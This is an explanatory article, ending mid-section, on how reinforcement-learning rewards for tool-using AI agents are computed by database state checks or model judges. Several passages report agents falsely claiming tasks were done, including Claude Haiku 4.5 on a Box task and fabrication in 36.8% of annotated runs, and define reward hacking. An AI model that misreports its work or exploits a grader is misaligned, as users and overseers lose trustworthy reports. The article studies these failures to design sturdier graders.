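# Rewarding AI agents by checking the database or by asking a model judge

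## How an agent is trained on a score

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling programs, for example to look up orders, book flights or edit customer records. Developers train agents largely by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and a training procedure adjusts the model to make the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The grader can be a program that inspects the database after the agent has finished, or a second language model that reads a record of the attempt and decides whether it succeeded. Both kinds of grader make mistakes, and the training procedure treats a wrong score the same way as a correct one.

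Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They found strong growth in training on office tasks, such as navigating the sales software Salesforce, filing reports and manipulating spreadsheets. The models often practise on clones of real websites and applications.

### Returning a water bottle

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a simulated online shop, and one of its tasks contains everything a training task needs. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Each order is a record, an entry with named fields. Order #W2890441 belongs to a customer named Mei Davis and includes a blue one-litre steel water bottle priced at $54.04.

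The agent cannot open the database itself, but it has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the data. In a tool call, the model writes the tool's name and arguments, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result comes back to the model as text. The relevant tool here is `return_delivered_order_items`, which takes an order number, the items to send back and the payment method to refund.

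Another language model plays the customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return the bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She then wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The correct outcome is one change to the data, the return of the bottle, and messages that tell her both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The shop's written policy also requires the agent to get her confirmation before it files the return.

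One complete attempt at this, with every message, tool call and result, is a rollout. Two rollouts of the same task rarely match, because a language model picks its words partly at random. To compare them fairly, the training system has to start each one from the same data. If eight rollouts shared a single database, the first to process the return would block the other seven from doing so. So each rollout gets its own copy of the shop, which the system can reset afterwards. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 small applications, each with its own database, and trained agents on about half of them. Each training step ran 16 rollouts of each of 64 tasks, which required 1,024 isolated copies.

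### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Without being shown the right movements, the robot learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, because its internal weights determine the probability of each possible next message or tool call. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the weights.

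How far a given rollout should shift them depends on what one would have expected. A reward of 1 is little news on a task where nearly every attempt earns it. An older method, PPO, typically trained a second model about as large as the first just to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed that second model. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples several attempts at the same task and takes their average reward as the expectation. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

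advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Other terms in the full formula limit how much a single update can change the model. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, explains how to switch this step off, because it may skew training according to how hard each question is.

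In this basic form, every step in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent asks Mei Davis a pointless question before correctly processing her return, the update also makes the agent more likely to ask such questions, because the score doesn't distinguish the steps that led to the correct result from those that didn't.

### One group of eight

Suppose three of eight rollouts of the water-bottle task succeed. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, about 0.484. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

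The grader can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a failed rollout that the grader rewards. For example, the agent might never call the tool but tell Mei Davis that the return went through, and the grader might accept the claim. A false negative is a successful rollout that the grader rejects. The table gives the numbers for the same eight rollouts under different verdicts.

| Verdicts | Rollouts rewarded | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
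|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One false positive | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One false negative | 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One of each | 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

If the grader gives one false positive, the failed rollout's weight rises from −0.77 to +1.00, so the update encourages the false assurance as strongly as a real return. The weight of each of the three real successes falls from +1.29 to +1.00. If the grader instead gives one false negative, a correct rollout's weight drops from +1.29 to −0.58, so the update discourages it, and the other two successes gain weight.

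In the last row, the grader makes one error of each kind, and every figure is the same as it would be with error-free grading. An engineer who watched only the average reward would not notice that the update promotes one failure and suppresses one success.

If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Each rollout has a weight change that would make it more likely. For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a group's update equals the average of these changes over its successful rollouts minus the average over its failed ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

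Unanimous groups are common. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of eight is unanimous with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% for a task the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% over a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. *DAPO* (2025) proposed discarding these groups and sampling more until the batch is full of mixed ones. People who build training tasks try to avoid unanimous groups when designing the tasks. Several of those Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed on at least 2 or 3% of attempts, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

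A single grading error can change what the policy learns from a whole group. If all eight rollouts fail on a hard task but the grader rewards one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, and the other seven get −0.38. The group should have left the policy unchanged, but it now pushes the policy towards whatever led the grader to make that mistake. If the grader instead rejects the only correct rollout in a group, the rewards are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that rare success.

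### Counting a grader's errors

To say how good a grader is, one needs many rollouts whose true outcome is known, usually because people have examined them. Take 1,000 rollouts, 400 of them real successes (the counts are invented for illustration):

| | Grader rewards | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 360 | 40 false negatives | 400 |
| Task not done | 30 false positives | 570 | 600 |

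Precision is the share of rewarded rollouts that really succeeded, which in the table is 360 out of 390, or 92%. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader rewards, 360 out of 400, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of failures that it rewards, 30 out of 600, or 5%. The false-negative rate is the share of real successes that it doesn't reward, 40 out of 400, or 10%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that rule-based checkers of mathematics answers have a precision of at least 0.99 but an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. Almost all the answers they accept are right, but they reject roughly one right answer in ten, often because of notation or formatting.

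Precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. If only 100 of the 1,000 rollouts succeed and both error rates stay as they are in the table, the grader rewards 90 successes and 45 failures. A third of the rewards then go to failures, so precision falls to 67%. This is roughly the situation early in training on a hard task.

Sometimes "success" has no settled meaning, though all this assumes it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task, from the successor to τ-bench, in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer was better off than under the expected solution, but the test recorded a failure. Whether that was a false negative depends on whether the task was to serve the customer or to follow the policy as intended.

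### Two kinds of grader

A state check is a program that compares the stored data before and after the agent acts, or compares the final data with a target state, which is the data a correctly completed task should leave. For Mei Davis, the target state contains a return for one water bottle on order #W2890441, with the refund going to the right card and no other record changed. Nothing the agent writes in the conversation can affect that comparison. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. State checks are fast and cheap and give the same answer every time. Their usual weakness is that they can fail a valid result the programmer did not foresee.

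A model judge is a language model that reads the task and the rollout, often with a list of criteria, and gives a verdict. It can assess things the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation or explained the two savings clearly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) formalises a version in which the judge answers yes or no to each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. Model judges handle open-ended tasks and unexpected solutions better than code does, but they cost more, can give different verdicts on the same rollout, and need calibration against human graders. Some developers combine the two methods. Wang and colleagues, for instance, gave their judge the results of a database comparison along with the rollout.

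### What a verifiable reward promises

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a deterministic function, such as a comparison with a known answer, replaces a learned reward model. A correct answer earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, similarly distinguishes preference tuning, which trains a model against a learned judge, from training with verifiable rewards, which uses a program. By this distinction, a state check provides a verifiable reward. Some usage is less strict, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* calls rewards from a judge with a list of criteria "semi-verifiable".

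"Verifiable" means that anyone can rerun the check on the same rollout and get the same score, but the check may still test the wrong thing. For example, a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and it will make that error every time. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. In another example from Dharna and colleagues, a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible might hide things under the tables.

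Theory gives a reason to doubt that any check can rule out reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in for the true reward "unhackable" if raising the expected score on the stand-in can never lower the expected true reward. They showed that if the policy may be any rule for choosing actions, including rules that choose at random, a stand-in that is not equivalent to the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. The result concerns guarantees over every possible policy, so it does not establish how often a particular agent will find a flaw in a particular check.

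The water bottle example has such a flaw. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that full reward on their test may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success, because an agent can file the return without asking the customer to confirm it. If that agent still leaves exactly the right records and includes both figures in its messages, GRPO gives its rollout the same advantage as one in which the agent asked first.

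## The case for checking the database

Yao and colleagues accepted that their test can reward an agent that processes a return without confirmation, because the test replaces noisy human opinion with a comparison of two databases. Grading requires no judgement beyond what went into writing the task.

A correct rollout makes the change the user asked for and changes nothing else. In software specification, the requested change is called the postcondition, and the requirement that nothing else changes is called the frame condition. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applied these terms to the grading of agents. They are useful for comparing state checks, which differ mostly in how they treat the frame condition.

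### One permitted final database

A τ-bench task has an instruction for the model that plays the customer and an answer key that the agent never sees. The key lists the tool calls that should change the data and, for some tasks, strings that must appear in the agent's messages. For Mei Davis, the key contains the strings "54.04" and "41.64" and a single call to the return tool, with her order number, the water bottle's item number and her credit card as arguments.

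Every tool is an ordinary Python function whose effect depends only on its arguments and the current data. Running the listed call on a fresh copy of the shop therefore always produces the same contents, and those contents are the target state. The reward is a product of two factors:

r = r_action × r_output

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target state and 0 otherwise. The factor r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required string and 0 otherwise. If either factor is 0, the reward is 0.

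In a passing rollout, the agent finds Mei Davis's account, reads her order and looks up cheaper pet beds and office chairs. It explains that the shop allows only one of the two requests, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She chooses and confirms the return, and the agent submits it with the right item and card. The lookups don't change the data, so the return is the only difference from the starting copy, and r_action is 1. Both amounts appear in the messages, so r_output is also 1, and the rollout gets a reward of 1.

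Now suppose the agent has the same conversation but then files the exchange. The messages still contain both amounts, so r_output is 1. The order shows an exchange where the target state has a return, so r_action is 0 and the reward is 0. An agent can also fail on r_output by filing the correct return but telling her she would save "about $54" or "about $42".

The comparison covers the whole database, so it tests both that the agent made the requested changes and that it changed nothing else. An agent fails if it returns the bottle but also changes the customer's address, or if it refunds the wrong card.

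This strictness works only if each task has exactly one acceptable final database, and most of the work of building τ-bench went into ensuring that. If an instruction doesn't mention a payment method, the simulated customer may name a different one each time, so two equally good rollouts can leave different data. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on it, read the conversation and tightened the wording, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times and examined every task that the agent rarely or never solved, since constant failure can mean a faulty answer key. In Mei Davis's case, the instruction that she prefers whichever option saves her more money settles the choice between the return and the exchange.

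### Tests on the tables that changed

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024, simulates everyday apps such as Gmail, Spotify, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. The agent writes Python code that calls the apps' programming interfaces. *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models for these tasks, reports an average of 9.8 calls per task.

AppWorld's task writers do not store a complete target state. They write assertions by hand, which are statements about the final data that must all be true. One task asks the agent to send Venmo payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three. According to Abrich, the tests look at the agent's answer and then at the data:

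- which tables changed;
- whether all earlier payment requests are still there, unedited;
- whether the new requests match the expected shares, person by person.

The checks on tables and earlier requests cover the frame condition, and the matching of new requests covers the postcondition. AppWorld builds three tasks from this template, with different diners and amounts. A task counts as completed only if every test passes.

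An assertion checks only what it mentions. The test writer can therefore accept several final databases, which τ-bench's rule cannot do, but anything the writer forgets goes unchecked. For example, Abrich found that an agent can send the same payment request twice and still pass, because no test counts the new requests.

### Accounting for every change

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) combines flexible assertions with a strict rule for everything the assertions don't cover. It includes replicas of four workplace services (the messaging app Slack, the file store Box, the project tracker Linear and Google Calendar) and 224 tasks for them.

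Each rollout starts in a new environment with its own section of a PostgreSQL database, filled from a template. The system copies every table before the agent starts, giving a snapshot T_before. While the agent works, software intercepts its web requests and sends them to the replica, so a message addressed to slack.com ends up in the test database. When the agent finishes, the system takes a second snapshot, T_after, and computes the state diff:

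Δ_add = T_after \ T_before

Δ_del = T_before \ T_after

Δ_mod = {(x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′}

The backslash means "the rows in the first set that are not in the second". In the last line, x is a row from before the rollout, x′ is a row from after it, and pk is the primary key, an identifier that stays the same for as long as the row exists. Without the keys, renaming a file would look like deleting one row and adding another. The matching key shows that it is one edit to one file.

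The task's requirements take the form of assertions about the diff. Each one names a kind of change, a table, conditions on the fields, and the number of rows that should fit. One of the Box tasks asks the agent to find two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the root folder. The agent should delete the misfiled copy, read the other one, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. A correct rollout would leave a diff like this (the keys, file details and times are invented):

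| Change | Table | Key | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deleted | files | 812 | folder: root | (no row) |
| updated | files | 467 | tags: none; updated_at: 09:00 | tags: Latin_America; updated_at: 09:14 |

Two assertions describe it:

| Change | Table | Conditions | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| deleted | files | key is 812 | 1 |
| updated | files | key is 467; tags contain "Latin_America" | 1 |

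The `updated_at` field records when the agent acted, which no task author can know in advance, so the task lists it as an ignored field.

The closed-world rule then requires that every change in the diff either match an assertion or involve only ignored fields. Write clean = 1 if the diff satisfies this rule and clean = 0 if it contains any unexplained change. Agent-Diff reports two results for each task:

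pass = clean × (1 if all assertions hold, otherwise 0)

score = clean × (number of assertions that hold)

The diff above passes with a score of 2 out of 2. If the agent deletes the stray copy but forgets the tag, the diff is clean but only one assertion holds, so the rollout fails with a score of 1. If the agent does both jobs but also posts a comment on the file, both assertions hold, but no assertion covers the new row in the comments table, so clean is 0 and the score is 0. The expected count catches repeated actions. If the task calls for one Slack message and the agent posts it twice, two rows fit the conditions and the assertion fails.

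τ-bench requires the entire final database to be identical to the target, so it should catch an accidental change to unrelated data. Pysklo and colleagues, however, write that it would miss such a change because it checks only the target state. Agent-Diff's real advance over τ-bench is that it permits some variation. A task author can exempt a timestamp, or accept any event whose title contains a given phrase, and the check will still fail a rollout for any change the author hasn't allowed for.

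The closed-world rule also changes the kind of error an author's oversight causes. If an AppWorld author forgets a test, some bad rollouts pass (false positives). In Agent-Diff, if the author forgets that a correct solution has to create a folder, the new folder counts as a side effect and good rollouts fail (false negatives). These false negatives are easier to find because running the correct solution once exposes them, whereas a missing test stays hidden until an agent does the wrong thing.

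### Why builders trust stored data

Most requests can be completed correctly in many ways. An agent can read Mei Davis's order before or after it looks up office chairs, or make a mistake and correct it, and still record the correct return. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives this as the reason τ-bench, its successor τ²-bench and AppWorld all check the final state and ignore the sequence of calls. The paper proposes checking the final state too, but having a language model infer it from the transcript to avoid building the database.

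The alternative is to compare the agent's calls with a reference list. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) did this for agents working with Atlassian's business software. A program computes the reward from the tool calls, including their argument values and order, in less than a second and without a live service. This is a verifiable reward because a program computes it, but it does not check the state of the database. Whoever writes the program has to decide in advance which differences in order and wording matter, and an agent that reaches the right result by an unforeseen route can lose reward.

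A state check is also unaffected by what the agent says about its work. Pysklo and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise research files into a "hub", a Box feature newer than most of the tested models' training data. Without documentation, it tried an unrelated feature called Collections, got empty responses, and reported that the task was done. The database contained no hub, so the run failed. A language model that annotated 3,955 of the benchmark's runs found some fabrication, such as an invented result, action or piece of data, in 36.8% of them, though that figure depends on the annotating model's accuracy.

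Abrich tested the same property directly on 48 AppWorld tasks by editing the reference solutions so that they claimed success but changed nothing. AppWorld's tests rejected all 48. They also rejected all 33 rollouts in which Abrich had replaced one written value with a different legal one. Abrich wrote these edits by hand after reading the tests, so the results do not give an error rate for real agents' mistakes, but a comparison of stored data should catch every false claim of success.

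Then there is repeatability. Yao and colleagues wanted to know how reliably an agent solves the same task, and they defined a measure called pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts all succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark averages this over tasks. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. The grader contributed nothing to this drop, because the same final data and the same messages always get the same verdict. With a less consistent grader, the measure would be hard to interpret. If a grader rejected one success in ten at random, an agent that never failed would appear to succeed eight times in a row only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time.

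Training benefits in the same way. When a state check assigns the rewards, two rollouts in a GRPO group with the same final data and the same required strings receive the same advantage.

The last main argument for checking the database is that it can reveal side effects. In a transcript, an unwanted change is one tool call among many, and the tool's response may not list everything the call changed. For example, when an AppWorld agent sends a payment request, the app also creates a notification. A state diff lists every new row, including rows nobody thought to look for. The grader must use the whole diff to get the full advantage, as τ-bench's comparison and Agent-Diff's closed-world rule do. AppWorld's tests catch only the side effects that their assertions cover.

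### What a state check needs

The data must be the same at the start of every rollout, and no other process may change it during the rollout. Replicas can guarantee this, but hosted commercial software often can't. Abrich also audited WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the workplace software ServiceNow. The shared ServiceNow installation allowed only one rollout at a time, and other users could write to it, so the clean-up afterwards covered only what the test's own user had written. Training runs like the one with 1,024 isolated copies are impossible under these conditions.

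Even with isolated copies, a crashed server can look like a failed task. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, remove a rollout from its group if the serving software reports that it caused the crash. If the agent caused the crash, for example by filling the memory, the rollout counts as a failure. For AppWorld, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes restarting the server, rerunning the rollout up to five times, and aborting the whole training step if it still fails.

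A state check also needs to read all the data that a task could affect. Outsiders cannot copy the tables behind the real Slack, so Pysklo and colleagues built replicas from public documentation. A replica only has to respond like the original to the requests that the benchmark's tasks involve, so they did not try to reproduce the services completely. To test the replicas, they sent identical requests to the real service and the replica and compared the structure of the responses, including field names, data types and error codes. Building such a replica takes much more work than writing a prompt for a model judge.

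Finally, the task's author must be able to determine the outcome in advance. The request itself may be vague. In 20 of Agent-Diff's 224 tasks, the prompt is highly ambiguous because reviewers removed identifiers or added similar records as distractions, yet the agent can still work out from the data which record the user means. But if the task is to write a tactful reply to a complaint, the database can show that a reply exists and who received it, while no target state can specify what a tactful reply contains. A question that the agent answers in conversation leaves no record, which is why τ-bench needs its list of required strings.

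### State checks as training rewards

Several groups have trained agents on these benchmarks since 2025, with rewards that differ in ways their shared label "verifiable" does not reveal.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, used the database check alone. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters by GRPO on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with eight rollouts per task and GPT-4o as the customer. They dropped the factor r_output because they had observed that requiring agents to mention certain information interfered with learning the correct tool calls. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They argue that this leaves agents free to find their own way to complete a task and gives them no credit for well-formed tool calls that achieve nothing. However, in the water-bottle task, an agent that files the return but never tells Mei Davis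 either amount would now earn full reward.

Their largest model scored 67.3 on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 45.4 on its airline tasks, matching or beating much bigger open models. Not all of this performance came from the state check, since the models were first trained on about 2,000 example conversations.

Pu and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B and used no example solutions. They trained on 90 AppWorld tasks, and they had two ways to turn a task's M tests into a reward:

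all-or-nothing reward = 1 if all M tests pass, otherwise 0

fractional reward = (number of tests passed) ÷ M

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward. Rollouts can then differ in reward even when none of them completes the task, so the model can learn from groups in which every rollout fails. But this also rewards the agent for work it hasn't done. For example, a test that no earlier payment request has disappeared passes before the agent does anything. ProCredit, another method that Abrich discusses, therefore gives partial credit only for tests that failed at the start.

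Pu and colleagues chose the all-or-nothing reward and made the groups larger so that fewer would be unanimous. For a task that the policy solves one time in twenty, going from eight rollouts to 32 raises the share of mixed groups from 34% to 81%. After 90 training steps, the model's success rate rose from 32.4% to 83.2% on AppWorld's standard test tasks, and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder set that includes apps absent from training. When they retrained with groups of eight, the result on the standard tasks was 16.4 points lower. Switching to the fractional reward lowered the result by only 1.8 points, which could be chance, as they ran each variant once.

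These are large gains, and the results on tasks with unfamiliar apps show that the model did more than memorise 90 solutions. But the same kind of test produced both the training reward and the final score, so if AppWorld's tests tend to have the same sort of gap in both sets, the score would not reveal it.

Training can fail even when the reward is correct. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained models on τ-bench's airline tasks with a reward of 1 if a hash of the final database (a short code computed from its contents) matched the target's. With ordinary GRPO, a model with 30 billion parameters fell from 58.0% to 54.0% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. With a variant that calculates advantages turn by turn but still rewards only the final outcome, it rose to 68.0%. A model with 4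 billion parameters went from 63.8% to 64.6%. Each score comes from 200 conversations. If those are treated as independent, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so the smaller model's gain could easily be noise, while the larger model's is probably real.

Modecrua and colleagues got their best results, 69.5% and 66.7%, by adding rewards for individual turns that matched the answer key, so those runs did not rely on a state check alone. In a first attempt, they gave a little credit for every lookup, and both models ended up worse than before training. They then examined 5,952 rollouts, found that lookups were equally common in successful and failed ones, and set that credit to zero.

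Other work uses the state check to test the training reward rather than as part of it. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) trained a model to write small on-screen forms for tasks such as choosing a flight. Testing a form requires a simulated user to fill it in and a second agent to carry out the request, which is impractical for every rollout, so a model judge scored the forms during training. For a sample of rollouts, the system ran the full process and checked the resulting database. When a form that the judge had scored highly led to the wrong final data, the system used that case to revise the judge's criteria.

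## The case for a model judge

A model judge needs only a record of the attempt and written instructions, so it can grade tasks for which nobody has built a replica or a target state. It can also grade the conversation itself.

### From a transcript to a reward

The developer first chooses what to show the judge. The transcript is the obvious choice for an agent that works through tool calls. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that call tools in parallel, the judge receives the user's task, the tool results and the agent's final answer. Agents that click through websites also leave a visual record. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) receives the goal, each action with its web address and the agent's reasoning, the first and last screenshots, and a text description of the final page.

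Developers sometimes withhold material from a judge on purpose. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier judge, WebJudge, that sees the agent's actions and selected screenshots but not its final answer, because the agent may have made that answer up. Withholding the agent's answer would not work for Mei Davis's request, because the two amounts she asked for appear only in the agent's messages.

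Next come the instructions. A short prompt for her task might read (invented for illustration):

> You are grading a customer-service agent. You will see the shop's policy, the customer's request and the full transcript. Treat tool results as evidence and the agent's statements as unverified claims. Answer yes or no to each criterion and cite the line that supports your answer. Give the overall verdict last.
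>
> 1. A tool result shows a return of the water bottle on order #W2890441, with the refund going to the credit card.
> 2. No tool result shows any other change.
> 3. The agent told the customer both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.
> 4. The customer confirmed the return before the agent filed it.

Suppose the agent states both amounts and files the return in the same step, without waiting for a reply. The judge's verdict might be:

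| Criterion | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return filed | yes | The return tool's reply lists the bottle and the card |
| No other change | yes | Every other call was a lookup |
| Both amounts stated | yes | Both are in the agent's last message |
| Confirmation first | no | The return precedes the customer's reply |
| **Overall** | **failure** | |

τ-bench would give this rollout full reward.

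The prompt puts the overall verdict last because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* also answers questions about side effects, repeated actions and efficiency before it decides whether the agent succeeded.

Finally, a program turns the verdict into a number. The reward here is 0 if every criterion must hold, or 0.75 if the reward is the share of criteria met. Under the second rule, an agent that got Mei Davis's confirmation and stated both amounts but never filed the return would also get 0.75. *ParaAgent* avoids this kind of result by capping the reward. Its judge rates an answer's quality, faithfulness to the tool results and usefulness. An answer that passes on all three gets 1.5, and failing any of them limits the reward to 0.5. An answer with claims that the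 tool results don't support gets at most 0, and a missing answer gets −0.5. If the judge malfunctions, the system flags the rollout instead of scoring it. If a program can grade the task, its score replaces the judge's.

### What a judge can take into account

Some things users care about may leave no trace in the data, including whether the agent got their consent, refused a request correctly or explained itself clearly. For example, if a customer demands a refund that the shop's policy forbids, the database should stay unchanged. It will be the same whether the agent explains the rule clearly, explains it confusingly or gives up without a word, so the only way to know which happened is to read the transcript.

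A judge can also recognise a good result that its designer did not foresee. For instance, it can accept "about $54" as close enough, where τ-bench would fail the agent. Rosset and colleagues ask their judge whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that such a user would accept $5.95 rounded to $6, or a table booked through OpenTable when the user had named its competitor Resy, but not an unrequested warranty. The Resy example is debatable, as a user with credit on Resy would probably disagree. The designer no longer has to list every acceptable result, but still has to decide how far an agent may depart from what the user said.

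Some failures are not the agent's fault, so Rosset and colleagues produce two scores. The outcome score is 1 if the agent achieved the user's goal and 0 otherwise. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, counting only criteria that apply. If an agent finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password, it gets full process credit and an outcome score of 0, whereas a state check would show only that there is no order.

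A model judge can also be used with software that nobody can copy or reset. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to older systems in finance and healthcare, industrial control software and many closed-source applications that have no programming interface. An agent can still operate them through the screen, and a judge can read the same screens.

### Writing better criteria

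Writing a list like the one for Mei Davis by hand for every task would be slow, so Rosset and colleagues have a language model draft the criteria, together called a rubric. They found recurring faults in these drafts. The model adds requirements that the user never stated. It also writes criteria that depend on one another, so an agent that opens the wrong order loses points again for the wrong item, the wrong card and the wrong amount. If the model sees the rollout while drafting, it tailors the criteria to what the agent did.

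Their system therefore drafts the rubric from the task alone and scores it in a separate step. It marks some criteria as conditional. For example, a user might want organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, and only the criterion that fits the shop's stock counts. The system scores the rubric once from the agent's actions and again with the relevant screenshots, and a difference between the two scores can reveal an invented claim. A further pass looks for side effects, since no rubric can list everything an agent might do wrong.

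Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in their judge's agreement with human labels to rubric design. The finished system has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, so a good judge can also take substantial engineering. Unlike a replica of Slack, the judge works on any website.

### Reading a score from probabilities

A judge that gives a whole-number score discards information. Before a language model writes a score, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose it assigns 0.9 to a score of 5 and 0.1 to a 4 for one rollout, and 0.6 to a 5, 0.3 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 3 for another. The most likely score is 5 both times, but the average scores, weighted by probability, are 4.9 and 4.5.

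Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use this average as the score. Their judge sees two rollouts of the same task and rates each on a scale of 20 levels, with letters standing for the levels so that the program can read off their probabilities. The score of a rollout is

R = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p_ck(g) × φ(g)

Here p_ck(g) is the probability of level g on the k-th reading under criterion c, and φ(g) is the numerical value of that level. The formula averages over C criteria and K repeated readings. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the work meets the specification, the output has the right form, and the logs are free of errors.

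Kwok and colleagues tested this on pairs of one successful and one failed rollout from Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. With ordinary whole-number scores, the judge gave both rollouts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. With averaged scores there were no ties, and the judge ranked the successful rollout higher 74.7% of the time from a single reading, about as often as with 16 ordinary readings combined. Combining 16 readings with averaged scores raised this to 77.5%. Using all three criteria gave 78.3%, while the best single criterion gave 76.4%.

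These are modest gains, and the judge still preferred the failed rollout in more than a fifth of the pairs. Averaging removes rounding and random variation, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes on every reading. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. The successful agent compared its new query with the original on the real database, while the failed one created a different database to test on. Over 100 judgements on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge preferred the successful rollout 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. Averaged scores on a 20-level scale favoured the successful rollout 77 times and the failed one 23 times. Settling the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 right answers, so the probabilities contained useful information.

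Most of the results concern choosing the best of several finished attempts. Doing this raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%, compared with the 92.1% that perfect choices would have given. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated health records, the success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.3%.

There is less evidence from training. Kwok and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with GRPO, adding the judge's score to the usual rewards for correctness and format, and the model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. In an experiment with a robot-control model, a similar addition cut the number of steps by a factor of about 1.8. Like partial credit for passed tests, a finer score lets a model learn from a group in which every attempt fails, but the update then favours whichever failure the judge scored highest. Both experiments also used an ordinary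 reward, so neither shows what happens when the judge's score is the only reward.

### Judges that query the environment

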